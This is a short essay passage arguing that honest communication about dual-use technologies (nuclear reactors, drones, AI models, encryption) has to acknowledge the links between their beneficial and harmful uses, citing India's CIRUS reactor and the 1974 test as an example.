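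Each of these methods could also help hide a real connection between civilian and military uses. Someone who believes that an enrichment plant has no military value may support it without knowing that the same centrifuges could make material for a bomb. Persuading people that the plant has no military value would reduce justified concern rather than stigma, because it would withhold information they need.

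Atoms for Peace came close to this. India received the CIRUS reactor after promising to use it peacefully, without international inspection, and used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. It would have been more honest to say that such a reactor could produce material for weapons, and to explain who would check and what they might miss.

The more two uses of a technology have in common, the less a speaker can honestly separate them. A hospital can say without qualification that MRI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A drone company can say that it doesn't arm its aircraft, but it can't say that nobody else could, because soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from ordinary camera drones. The company could still explain what it does to make misuse harder.

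Harmful and beneficial uses are even harder to separate for leading AI models. A company can truthfully say that most customers use its chatbot for harmless tasks such as writing letters, but not that these uses are unrelated to its research on more powerful AI if the same model speeds up that research. The company could instead publish what the model can do, let outsiders test it, and explain which abilities it has restricted.

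Acknowledging that a technology also has harmful uses does not necessarily make people reject its beneficial ones. Billions of people now have encryption switched on by default, although police and companies openly acknowledge that criminals use it too.
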